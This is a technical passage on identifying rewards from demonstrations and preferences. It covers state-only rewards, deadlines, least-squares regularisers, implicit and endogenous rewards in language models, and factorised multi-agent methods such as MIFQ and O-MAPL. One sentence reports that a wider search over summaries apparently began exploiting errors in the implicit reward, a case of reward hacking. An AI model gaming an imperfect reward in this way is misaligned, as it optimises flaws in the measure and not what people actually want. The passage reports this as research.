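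Fu and colleagues gave a condition for this kind of identification in 2018. Cao and colleagues found that it did not state the role of actions precisely, and that it is too weak on some readings. Their corrected version calls two states linked if some earlier state can lead to both, possibly under different actions. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. With deterministic transitions, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The same holds with random transitions if the actions are varied enough.

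The condition fails for someone whose states alternate on a fixed schedule. For example, a worker might spend every day in one of several offices and every night in one of several homes. We can add 1 to the reward in every home and subtract 1/γ from the reward in every office. The two changes cancel over each night and the following day, so they don't affect the worker's choices. Demonstrations can show which home the worker prefers, but not whether being at home is better than being at the office.

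The condition for identifying a state-only reward from one demonstrator is the same as for identifying a general reward from two discount factors in one environment. In both cases, the actions must lead to sufficiently different next states. But assuming that the reward depends only on the state is a much stronger assumption, because it excludes any direct penalty for acting, such as the effort of cycling uphill, unless the state includes that effort.

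### Deadlines

A fixed end to the task can also identify the reward. Kim and colleagues showed this in 2021 for deterministic environments with no final reward and a reward that does not change over time. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and to any known final reward.

Behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. On the last step, the agent has no future to consider, so its choice reveals differences in immediate reward. One step earlier, its choice also reflects the value of a single further step. In the two-state example with no final reward, an agent with the original reward moves from A with probability 0.74 when two steps remain and 0.81 when one remains. With the shifted reward, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.87. An observer can therefore tell which reward is right by watching many short episodes, which is impossible in the original, endless task however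 long they watch.

The required episode length depends on the environment. If transitions are deterministic, the agent can stay in its starting state, and every other state is at most d steps away, then d + 1 steps are enough, which is two steps in the example. If the agent can't stay put but can return to the start by loops of R and R′ steps, where R and R′ have no common factor, then d + RR′ steps are enough. Identification may fail if there is a chain of states that the agent can never visit at the same point in an episode. The analyst must also know when the demonstrator thinks the task will end, which is hard to determine for most human behaviour.

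### What a regulariser adds

Additional environments, deadlines and restrictions on the reward all narrow the feasible set by adding information or assumptions about the person. Regularisers, such as the χ² penalty in IQ-Learn and the least-squares step of Belomestny and colleagues, add only the analyst's preference for small rewards. The demonstrations provide no evidence for that preference, because every reward in the set fits them equally well.

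We can compute what least squares selects in the two-state example (a calculation not in the paper). The agent spends 40 per cent of its time at A and 60 per cent at B, so staying at A makes up 10 per cent of its steps and each of the other three actions makes up 30 per cent. Minimising the average squared reward with these weights gives the last column below.

| State and action | Original reward | Least-squares reward |
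|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.693 | −0.809 |
| A, move | 0.752 | 0.183 |
| B, stay | −0.347 | −0.010 |
| B, move | −0.693 | 0.096 |

The least-squares reward has an average square of 0.08, compared with 0.40 for the original. Both rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour perfectly. But if the original reward is the true one and "move" from A starts leading back to A, the agent will move 81 per cent of the time, while the least-squares reward predicts 73 per cent. The least-squares reward for moving from B is also positive, while the original is negative.

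The weights also make the selected reward depend on the environment. Two people with the same reward in different surroundings visit states at different rates, so least squares will generally select different rewards for them. An analyst with independent evidence that true rewards tend to be small could treat the penalty as a prior belief, but without that evidence the penalty is only a convenient way to choose a reward.

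### How much data the selected reward needs

When the target is unique, we can ask how quickly an estimate approaches it. Belomestny and colleagues answer this for the least-squares reward, shown for the example in the last column of the table above. They measure the squared error, averaged over the demonstrator's steps.

Suppose first that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and a family of policies, described by D parameters, that contains the demonstrator's. Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error then shrinks in proportion to Dτ/N. N is the number of recorded steps, and τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the demonstrator's position stops depending on where they started. Halving the error takes about four times as many steps. A long recording of someone who rarely leaves one part of the environment gives much less information than its length suggests,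 because its steps are so similar.

Without such a family, the rate depends on how smoothly the soft Q-function varies with the state. If the state consists of d numbers and the function has smoothness m (roughly, how many derivatives it has), the squared error shrinks like

N^(−2m/(2m + d)),

again apart from logarithmic factors. With m = 2 and a two-dimensional state, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data. With a ten-dimensional state, it takes about 128 times as much.

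Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Their lower bound is for a fixed function v, so it holds even when the analyst already knows v and only has to estimate the policy. The slow rate therefore comes from the difficulty of estimating the policy accurately, and the ambiguity about v is a separate problem. When the transition probabilities are known, converting the policy into the least-squares reward adds little error of its own, because the conversion is a projection, which cannot enlarge an error in this measure.

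In practice, the analyst has to estimate the transitions too. Belomestny and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this with a second, independent recording of the demonstrator and represents the unknown functions with a limited set of simpler ones. Its error bound has additional terms for both approximations. One of them includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 for γ = 0.9 and 100 million for γ = 0.99. The actual error may be far below the bound, but for demonstrators who plan far ahead, the guarantee is very weak unless the recordings are enormous.

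## What reward does a language model's training imply?

A language model writes one token at a time. This is a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each action appends its token to the text, so transitions are deterministic, and the episode ends with an end-of-text token. At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The soft policy has the same form, with Q-values in place of logits. Every language model is therefore the best soft policy for some reward, and the inverse soft Bellman operator can compute such a reward from the logits. Because transitions are deterministic, V(s′) can be computed from a single recorded text without the sampling bias that random transitions cause.

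### Comparisons of whole answers

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its original derivation treated a whole answer as one action, but *From r to Q∗* obtains the same loss token by token. The reference policy μ is usually the model before preference training, and γ is 1. In the KL-regularised version, the soft policy satisfies Q(s,a) = β log( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ) + V(s), so the operator gives

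r(s,a) = β log( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ) + V(s) − V(s′).

When we sum over an answer, the intermediate values cancel, as they do in IQ-Learn. Only the value of the prompt, V(s₀), remains, because nothing follows the last token and the value there is zero:

Σ r(s,a) = V(s₀) + β Σ log( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ).

Both answers start from the same prompt, so V(s₀) drops out of the comparison. The log-odds of preferring σ₁ to σ₂ are then

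β Σ over σ₁ of log( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ) − β Σ over σ₂ of log( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ).

With γ below 1, a term (1 − γ)V(s) would remain for every intermediate state, and training would need an estimate of V, as it does in IPL. Because these terms cancel, this kind of data also can't distinguish whether people judge by summed reward or by regret. An answer's summed advantages differ from its summed rewards only by V(s₀), so the two models predict the same preferences.

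Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. The reference model answers "Unsure" half the time, and otherwise writes "It's" followed by "Canberra" (40 per cent) or "Sydney" (60 per cent). DPO changes the shares of the two cities to 80 and 20 per cent and leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged. With β = 1, these invented numbers give log-ratios of 0 for "It's", 0.69 for "Canberra" and −1.10 for "Sydney". The gap of 1.79 between the cities implies that Canberra would be preferred to Sydney 86 per cent of the time.

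The same comparisons would fit a reward of 5 for "It's", −4.31 for "Canberra" and −6.10 for "Sydney". More generally, we can move reward between the tokens of an answer in any way that preserves the differences between the answers' total rewards for each prompt. These changes are exactly the potential shaping terms Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ = 0 at the end of every text. *From r to Q∗* proves that they leave both the preferences and the best policy unchanged. One reward that fits puts the whole total on the last token, which is where systems with a separate reward model usually assign it. The log-ratio also fits, and it equals the advantage. It measures how much a token changed the prospects of the answer, which may have little to do with any reward for the token itself.

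The log-ratios can still be informative. In one test, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with labels only for whole summaries. In one post, a job-seeker had received an offer of $38,000. When the researchers changed the offer in a correct summary to $250,000 and the job to a management position, the log-ratios were low on the altered words and changed little on the others. This is encouraging, but it rests on a handful of examples, and the researchers call for larger studies.

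A second test was to search for the most probable summary. According to the derivation, this is the same as searching for the summary with the highest reward minus the KL penalty. Keeping five candidate texts at a time instead of one improved the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more than five produced much longer summaries and a lower win rate, probably because the search had begun to exploit errors in the implicit reward.

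The sign of a log-ratio means little on its own. Its average over tokens drawn from μ is −β KL(μ‖π), which is never positive. After "It's", for example, the average is 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 1.10 = −0.38. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers before starting DPO. The average implicit reward of those answers then has to fall below zero as π moves away from μ, even though people preferred them.

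### Imitating text

Ordinary next-token training uses no comparisons. It raises the log-probability of each token in a collection of text, such as web pages or, in supervised fine-tuning, good answers to prompts. If Q is the logits, this log-probability is (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β, which is the inverse Q-learning objective without a regulariser. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, conclude that the logits already solve that problem. Applying the operator to them gives what they call the endogenous reward:

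r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

The total endogenous reward of an answer is β times the log-probability of the answer, plus V of the prompt. The more probable of two answers to the same prompt therefore has the higher total endogenous reward.

Treating this reward as a measure of quality requires assuming that the text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this assumption alongside deterministic transitions. It is plausible for a curated set of answers, but much less plausible for the web, where a common mistake can be more probable than a rare correct answer.

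Li, Xu and colleagues accept that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would not identify the true reward, so they instead bound the error in predicted preferences between answers. For answers of H tokens, the predicted preference probability is wrong by at most βHε/2, where ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With β = 1, answers of 500 tokens and an ε of only 0.01, the bound is 2.5 (a calculation not in the paper), which is uninformative because no probability can be wrong by more than 1.

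Their experiments are more persuasive than the bound. They used the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without further training, to pick the better of two answers on the RM-Bench benchmark. The table compares the reward's accuracy, in per cent, with that of two trained reward models and of a method that asks the same Qwen model whether an answer is correct.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Overall |
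|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-Reward (340B) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Asking the model | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matched trained reward models without any preference labels, which is notable, but its overall score came mainly from chat. It did worse than both trained models on maths and code, and no better than guessing on the hard pairs.

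The endogenous reward also depends on the prompt. With a prompt describing academic preferences, it matched 77 per cent of the academic labels in another dataset and 53 per cent of the entertainment labels. With a prompt about literature and art, it matched 63 per cent of the labels in that field and about a third of those in the other three. Li, Xu and colleagues regard this as a useful form of control. It also means that one model has many endogenous rewards, and the user chooses between them through the prompt.

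They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, which raised its average score on five maths benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. The formula for an answer's total reward suggests a possible explanation. With an entropy bonus at the original temperature, the model is already the best policy for its endogenous reward, so training would change nothing. Without the bonus, the best policy always writes the single most probable answer. (This is a deduction from the formula, not a result in the paper.) Any improvement then comes from giving more probability to answers the model was already likely to write. That probably helps in maths, where departures from the likely answer are often mistakes. In their example, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, and the trained model did not.

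The same concentration could do harm where variety matters. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) studies open-ended writing and attributes a "triviality bias" to rewards based on a model's own log-probabilities. Its correction compares a model specialised in the task with a general one. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that a model could also amplify biases from its training data, and suggest adding occasional feedback from people or fixed rules.

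### Rewards from fine-tuning

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) starts from IQ-Learn and reaches the same equivalence. With γ = 1 and no penalty on the size of the reward, IQ-Learn's objective becomes the log-probability of the expert's tokens. Fine-tuning is therefore IQ-Learn without the penalty that selects one reward from all those that fit.

They also prove that the error in the recovered reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The theorem needs a strongly convex penalty, which the fine-tuning case lacks. Its proof also assumes that the policy matches the expert exactly at the optimum. Under that assumption, the optimal reward would be whichever minimises the penalty, regardless of the demonstrations. With a squared penalty, that reward is zero everywhere, and its soft policy would maximise entropy. The theorem therefore gives weak support for trusting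 a reward from fine-tuning.

Their practical method does not rely on the theorem. It gives each token the reward

log π(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π is the fine-tuned model and π_half is a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. A plain log-probability is never positive, so adding it up over an answer favours short answers, and subtracting the earlier copy counteracts this. The difference measures what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning.

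In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for 5 hours of overtime, so the correct total is $460. Li, Vu and colleagues changed the 1.2 in the overtime calculation to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. As with the Reddit summaries, this is a single example.

For the main experiments, Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 demonstrations and then trained them further on the recovered reward. Both stages used the same prompts, so new prompts cannot explain any improvement. They report that the further training consistently improved the fine-tuned models' scores on four instruction-following tests, and that the final models matched or beat those trained with other methods that learn from demonstrations. However, language models wrote many of the demonstrations, so good scores do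 not show that the method recovers what people want.

### Is the token reward unique?

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present *LC-ERD*, a method for training models to reason from their own outputs, and claim that the reward computed from the logits is unique. They accept that rewards with the same policy can differ by potential shaping, but argue that the softmax must normalise the probabilities at every step, which fixes the potential and "effectively eliminates the reward ambiguity".

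As with Q-values, adding the same number to every logit in a state changes the computed rewards but not the probabilities, because normalisation cancels the shift. *From r to Q∗* identifies this arbitrary shift in the logits with the potential Φ. Two models that assign the same probability to every text can therefore have different logits, and the operator then returns a different reward for each.

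The Australian example shows how much freedom this leaves in choosing a reward. Suppose next-token training has produced a model that, as before, gives each first token a probability of 50 per cent, then gives Canberra 80 per cent and Sydney 20 per cent. Let the logits be 0 for both first tokens, 1.39 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". In the entropy version with β = 1, the model is the best soft policy for every reward in this table (a calculation not in the papers).

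| Token | From the logits | City logits raised by 5 | Log-probability | Reward on last token only | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.17 |
| It's | −1.61 | −6.61 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Canberra | 1.39 | 6.39 | −0.22 | −0.92 | 0.11 |
| Sydney | 0 | 5 | −1.61 | −2.30 | −1.28 |

In every column, the total for the answer "It's Canberra" is 1.39 higher than the total for "It's Sydney". The reward for "Canberra" itself is positive in some columns but not in others.

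Each of the last three columns comes from a condition added to make the reward unique. Setting V to zero in every state gives the log-probabilities, but this is only a convention. If we assume that people care only about the finished answer, we can put all the reward on its last token, which determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. This assumption is a claim about people, and it could be wrong if they also value the steps of an argument. Least squares gives the smallest reward that fits, weighting each token by how often the model writes it.

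Chen and colleagues describe their reward as the one with minimal norm. Minimal norm is a least-squares condition and would have the effect they attribute to the softmax, but neither next-token training nor the operator imposes it. In the table, the squared rewards in an average answer add up to 2.06 for the reward from the logits and 0.20 for the least-squares reward.

Their method does not depend on the claim, because before training it adds a shaping term that contains the same V with the opposite sign. The two V terms cancel, leaving the log-probability plus a correction for how far the model departs from a consensus of its own verified answers. The reward used in *Beyond Imitation* also contains no V. Both methods therefore use one reward chosen from the feasible set, which is enough to improve a policy.

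### Answers in different words

A reward chosen from the feasible set may still score unfamiliar text inaccurately. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained from the same language models, on the same preferences and with the same loss. The implicit kind uses DPO's log-ratio for the whole answer. The explicit kind applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the answer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

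| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Similar examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths answers in a different form | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The problem was starker in a smaller experiment, where reward models learned to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree, from four hand-written examples of each. Explicit and implicit models both ranked those examples perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones were right about 2 per cent of the time, so they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

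Razin and colleagues attribute this to how training changes the two rewards. Suppose that answers are a single token and that training adjusts only the last layer, which produces the logits. The softmax's normalising term is the same for both answers and cancels from the loss, so training changes only the weights of tokens that appear in the comparisons. Two tokens that never appeared keep equal implicit rewards, whatever they mean, and the implicit model ranks them no better than chance. An explicit model can do better, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations. In longer answers, raising one token's probability can lower that of another that would fit in the same place. Training on "Yes" may therefore reduce the reward of "Certainly", which could explain accuracies below 50 per cent.

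Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts an earlier explanation, that its task is harder because it must learn to do both. To separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ, the model needs to raise the probability of a right answer by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With β = 1 and δ = 3, a probability of one in a billion needs to rise to at most about 20 in a billion.

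They also tested the explanation on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models never generated a correct route, but they distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3 per cent of the time, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit models. Two other possible causes of the gap were the reference model in the log-ratio and the implicit model's use of partial answers. Removing the reference model did not close the gap, and neither did training explicit models on partial answers.

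Razin and colleagues do not know why implicit models trained on chat did better on maths and code, and they measured only how often the models ranked two answers correctly. One possible remedy is to keep token-level Q-values but train a separate network to estimate them, so the model that scores the text need not be the one that writes it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes such a method, Q-RM, which learns the values from preference data.

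The models in these experiments learned from preferences, so their accuracies do not carry over directly to endogenous rewards. But an endogenous reward also depends on exact wording, because its total is computed from the log-probability of one string of tokens. If a model is ten times as likely to write one phrasing of a correct answer as another phrasing of the same answer, the endogenous rewards of the two phrasings differ by 2.3β.

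## How is a team's reward learned when no single network can list all joint actions?

A language model's softmax runs over tens of thousands of tokens, which a computer can list at every step. A team's softmax runs over joint actions. Each extra agent with ten actions multiplies the number of joint actions by ten, so ten such agents have 10 billion. A network can still compute the Q-value of any one joint action given as input. But the inverse soft Bellman operator also needs the soft value V to compute a reward, and V sums over all the joint actions.

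One workaround is to run IQ-Learn or IPL separately for each agent, treating the team's demonstrations or labels as if they described that agent alone. Ten agents then need only 100 Q-values per step, but each learner leaves out the other agents' actions. In an example invented and calculated for this reference, each of ten agents adds either 0 or 1 to the team reward, and a Bradley–Terry judge compares two single steps. One agent adds 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. If the other nine add the same total in both steps, the judge prefers the first step 73 per cent of the time. If the other nine choose between 0 and 1 at random, this falls to 64 per cent, and a learner given only that one agent's actions infers a reward difference of 0.58 instead of 1.

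The problem with learning separately gets worse when an action's value depends on what a partner does. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. If the partner chooses at random, both actions earn one half on average, so a separate learner finds no difference between them.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) tested a fully centralised learner and agents that each learned independently using the team reward. This was ordinary reinforcement learning, where the team reward is known, and both approaches did poorly. The paper instead proposed value factorisation, which builds the team's Q-function from one local Q-function per agent.

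### Sums and monotone mixtures

Value decomposition networks (VDN) use a plain sum:

Q_tot(s,a) = Q₁(o₁,a₁) + Q₂(o₂,a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ,aₙ).

Each local function is a recurrent network, which summarises the agent's past observations. Training compares only the total with the team reward, so the local functions do not estimate anyone's expected reward. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points this out and notes that "utility" would be a more precise name for them.

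Because the total value is a sum of the agents' local values, the agents can maximise it by each picking the action with their own highest local value. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* gives this as the reason the method scales.

The log-sum-exp splits in the same way. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the sum over all joint actions becomes a product of one small sum per agent. Taking the logarithm gives

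V_tot(s) = V₁(o₁) + V₂(o₂) + … + Vₙ(oₙ),

where each Vᵢ is the soft value of that agent's own Qᵢ. (In the KL-regularised version, μ must also be a product of local policies.) Ten agents with ten actions each need 100 exponentials instead of 10 billion, and the joint soft policy is exactly the product of the agents' own softmax policies.

However, a sum cannot represent the matching game. In that game, switching from 0 to 1 helps an agent if its partner plays 1 and hurts it if the partner plays 0, but in a sum, switching has the same effect whatever the partner does. If we fit a sum to unlimited comparisons from this game, the best fit gives all four joint actions the same value.

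QMIX allows more general combinations by replacing the sum with a mixing network. The network's weights are never negative, so raising a local value can never lower the team value, and the agents' separate best choices form the best joint action. A second network, called a hypernetwork, computes the weights from the global state, so an agent can count for more in some states than in others. The agents don't need the global state after training because each acts on its local values.

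QMIX can't represent the matching game either, because its team value is monotonic in each agent's local value. If agent 1's local value is at least as high for action 0 as for action 1, the team value is also at least as high for 0 whatever the partner does, even when the partner plays 1 and agent 1 should match it.

Soft policies are harder to factorise, because a softmax depends on the sizes of the differences between values as well as their order. In the entropy version, the logarithm of the joint soft policy is (Q_tot − V_tot)/β. The logarithm of a product of local policies is a sum of local terms, so the joint policy factorises exactly only if Q_tot is a sum of local terms plus some function of the state. Other monotone mixtures preserve the best joint action but not, in general, the soft policy.

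### Imitating a team

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024), in *Inverse Factorized Soft Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, combine IQ-Learn with a mixing network. Their method, MIFQ, gives each agent a local Q-function and computes its soft value over that agent's own actions. Two mixing networks M_Q and M_V then produce the team values:

Q_tot = −M_Q(−Q₁, …, −Qₙ) and V_tot = M_V(V₁, …, Vₙ).

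Both networks can have several layers, with non-negative weights and convex activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers). The objective is IQ-Learn's, with the team values in place of the single agent's:

E_ρE[ Q_tot(s,a) − γE[V_tot(s′)] ] − (1 − γ) E[V_tot(s₀)].

Because M_V never decreases when a local value rises, the policies that minimise the objective are softmax policies, as in IQ-Learn, but with one for each local Q-function, so there is no need to compute a softmax over joint actions.

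For fixed mixing weights, the two minus signs around M_Q keep the objective concave in the local Q-values, just as IQ-Learn's objective is concave in Q. A network with non-negative weights and convex activations is a convex, non-decreasing function of its inputs. Reversing the sign of both its inputs and its output makes it concave, so Q_tot is concave. Each Vᵢ is convex in Qᵢ and M_V preserves convexity, so V_tot is convex and −V_tot is concave.

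Bui and colleagues also prove that the joint policy that solves the team problem is the collection of policies that solve the agents' local problems, a property they call individual-global consistency. The property holds for MIFQ's own objective, but it does not guarantee that the product of the agents' policies is the softmax of Q_tot, or that V_tot is the soft value of Q_tot. Suppose two agents each have local Q-values of 0 and 1, β is 1, and both mixers double their inputs and add them. Each agent picks its better action 73 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent under the softmax of Q_tot. Mixing the local soft values gives V_tot = 5.25, but the soft value of Q_tot is 4.25 (a calculation not in the paper). A reward computed as Q_tot − γE[V_tot(s′)] is therefore lower by γ than the exact operator's reward at any step that leads to this state. The discrepancy disappears if the mixers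 take a plain sum.

The drawback of a plain sum is that it can split the team problem into a separate problem for each agent. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, mixes local rewards instead of local Q-values. It proves that the split happens when both mixers are the same weighted sum with fixed weights. The team objective is then a weighted sum of the local objectives, so each agent can ignore the others. The proof covers the objective without a penalty on large rewards. With the χ² penalty, the objective no longer splits this way, because the square of a sum contains products of different agents' local rewards.

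### MIFQ's experiments

The earlier version tested MIFQ on three sets of games. In SMACv2, teams of five or ten StarCraft II units fight the game's built-in AI. The teams' make-up and starting positions vary between battles. In Gold Miner, two agents compete against two others to collect gold. The Multi Particle Environments are simple cooperative tasks, such as three agents spreading out to cover three landmarks. The researchers trained teams with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm, to provide the demonstrations. They used 4,096 for each StarCraft and Gold Miner task and 128 for each particle task.

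The table gives win rates in per cent for the two competitive games, averaged here from the published results, and scores for two particle tasks, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Method | StarCraft, 6 tasks | Gold Miner, 3 tasks | Spread | Speaker–listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 82 | 76 | −10.7 | −19.7 |
| Behavioural cloning | 10 | 21 | −23.6 | −28.6 |
| Separate IQ-Learn | 19 | 10 | −24.4 | −47.3 |
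| IQ-Learn with VDN | 29 | 13 | −24.1 | −46.6 |
| SQIL with QMIX | 25 | 24 | −28.4 | −148.5 |
| Multi-agent GAIL | 23 | 26 | −30.3 | −136.5 |
| MIFQ | 56 | 35 | −23.3 | −31.3 |

MIFQ's large lead on StarCraft probably does not come from the mixing network alone, because the SQIL version used the same mixing architecture and won less than half as often. IQ-Learn with VDN did better than separate IQ-Learn, perhaps because of the coupling through the χ² penalty, without which the two are equivalent. On the particle tasks, MIFQ did slightly better than behavioural cloning when agents had to spread out, but worse when one agent had to direct another by messages. All the methods performed well below the experts.

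Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Imitation by Learning and Sampling from Factorized Soft Q-Function*, return to the plain sum by combining IQ-Learn with VDN. They also extend the method to continuous actions, for which IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network. Instead of training one, they sample actions from the soft policy by taking noisy steps towards higher Q-values. They report better results than their baselines on the same three sets of games and on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents.

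### From comparisons to a team policy

O-MAPL, also by Bui, Mai and Nguyen, learns a team's reward from preference comparisons, as MIFQ does from demonstrations. It trains offline on pairs of recorded team trajectories, with the better one in each pair labeled.

Every agent has a local Q-function qᵢ(oᵢ,aᵢ) and, unlike in MIFQ, a separate local value function vᵢ(oᵢ). A mixing network with a single layer combines them linearly:

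Q_tot = Σ wᵢ^q qᵢ(oᵢ,aᵢ) + b_q and V_tot = Σ wᵢ^v vᵢ(oᵢ) + b_v,

with non-negative weights w. The team's implicit reward for a recorded step is

R = Q_tot(o,a) − γV_tot(o′),

where o is the joint observation (the list of all the agents' observations) and o′ is the next one. O-MAPL puts the sums of these rewards into the Bradley–Terry model and maximises

Σ over pairs of log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + Σ over steps of φ(R), with φ(R) = R − R²/2.

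The regulariser φ is largest at R = 1, so it pulls rewards towards 1, whereas IPL's penalty pulls them towards zero. For one comparison between two single steps, the best rewards are 1.34 for the preferred step and 0.66 for the other, which gives the label a probability of 66 per cent (a calculation not in the paper). The two rewards average 1 entirely because of the regulariser.

V_tot should be the soft value of Q_tot. O-MAPL approaches this without listing joint actions by adjusting the local functions vᵢ with the extreme-value loss that IPL uses to update V, where z = (Q_tot − V_tot)/β. This gives the exact soft value if V_tot can take any value in each state.

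However, the result depends on the data, which may cover only a small fraction of the joint actions. With ten agents and ten actions each, even a million steps recorded in the same state would include at most one in 10,000 joint actions. If every joint observation occurs only once in the data, a perfect fit sets V_tot equal to the Q-value of the one recorded action, which makes z zero everywhere. Useful estimates therefore depend on the networks generalising between similar observations.

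The last step gives each agent a policy πᵢ that it can use alone. As in IPL, the policy learns by weighted behaviour cloning, with a weight of e^z on each recorded action. The weight is 2.72 when the joint action's Q_tot is β above V_tot, and 0.37 when it is β below. All the agents' actions in a recorded step get the same weight, because the weight comes from the team's values.

The whole algorithm repeats these updates in turn:

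```
Input:  labelled pairs (σ₁ preferred to σ₂), γ, β
Create: local networks qᵢ, vᵢ and πᵢ for each agent i, and a mixer M

Repeat for a fixed number of training steps:
    Draw a batch of labelled pairs
    For each recorded step (o, a, o′) in the batch:
        Q_tot = M[ q₁(o₁,a₁), …, qₙ(oₙ,aₙ) ]
        V_tot = M[ v₁(o₁), …, vₙ(oₙ) ]
        R     = Q_tot − γ M[ v₁(o′₁), …, vₙ(o′ₙ) ]

    Update q and M to increase
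        Σ over pairs of log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂)  +  Σ over steps of φ(R)
    Update v to decrease
        the average of exp(z) − z − 1,  where z = (Q_tot − V_tot)/β
    Update each πᵢ to increase
        Σ over steps of exp(z) log πᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ)

Return π₁, …, πₙ
```

The theory treats the mixing weights and the biases b as constants, but in the algorithm a hypernetwork computes them from the joint observation for V_tot, and from the joint observation and joint action for Q_tot. A bias that depends on the joint action can take one value when two agents match and another when they don't, so O-MAPL's team Q-function can represent the matching game, which VDN and QMIX cannot. But with weights and biases that depend on the joint action, the log-sum-exp no longer splits into one part per agent, so the extreme-value loss is necessary even when each agent has only a few actions. The link between the local functions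 and the team's Q-function is also weaker, since the bias alone could fit the labels.

Bui and colleagues report that O-MAPL outperformed the methods they compared it with on most of their simulated tasks.

### How far the concavity result reaches

According to Proposition 4.1 in the O-MAPL paper, when the mixing network is linear, the regularised likelihood is concave in the local functions q and in the mixing weights w, and the extreme-value loss is convex in the local functions v. Bui and colleagues conclude that training is stable and, in theory, converges to a unique solution.

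The likelihood is concave in q when v and w are fixed, because R is then linear in q, and both the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood and φ are concave in the rewards. It is also concave in w when q and v are fixed. But it is not concave in q and w together, because R contains their product. For example, with a single agent and one comparison in which the preferred step has reward 0 and the rejected step has reward wq, the log-likelihood of the label is −log(1 + e^(wq)).

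| w | q | Reward of the rejected step | Log-likelihood | With φ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.31 | −0.81 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two, so a concave function could not be lower there (a calculation not in the paper). O-MAPL updates q and the mixer at the same time, the case the proposition does not cover.

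Holding v fixed also matters for concavity. If V_tot were always the exact soft value of Q_tot, the implicit reward would be concave in Q_tot, as it is in IQ-Learn. That is enough to make IQ-Learn's objective concave, because training only pushes up the rewards of the expert's steps. Learning from a comparison also pushes down the rewards of the rejected segment, and the negative of a concave function is convex, so the preference likelihood would not be concave in general, even for one agent. O-MAPL avoids this by alternating between updates to q and v. However, the two updates optimise different objectives, so the concavity or convexity of each does not guarantee that the alternation converges.

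The solution is also not unique in the local functions. With constant weights of 1, adding 5 to one agent's q and subtracting 5 from another's leaves Q_tot and the likelihood unchanged. As with IQ-Learn, the concavity does not carry over to the parameters of the neural networks that represent q.

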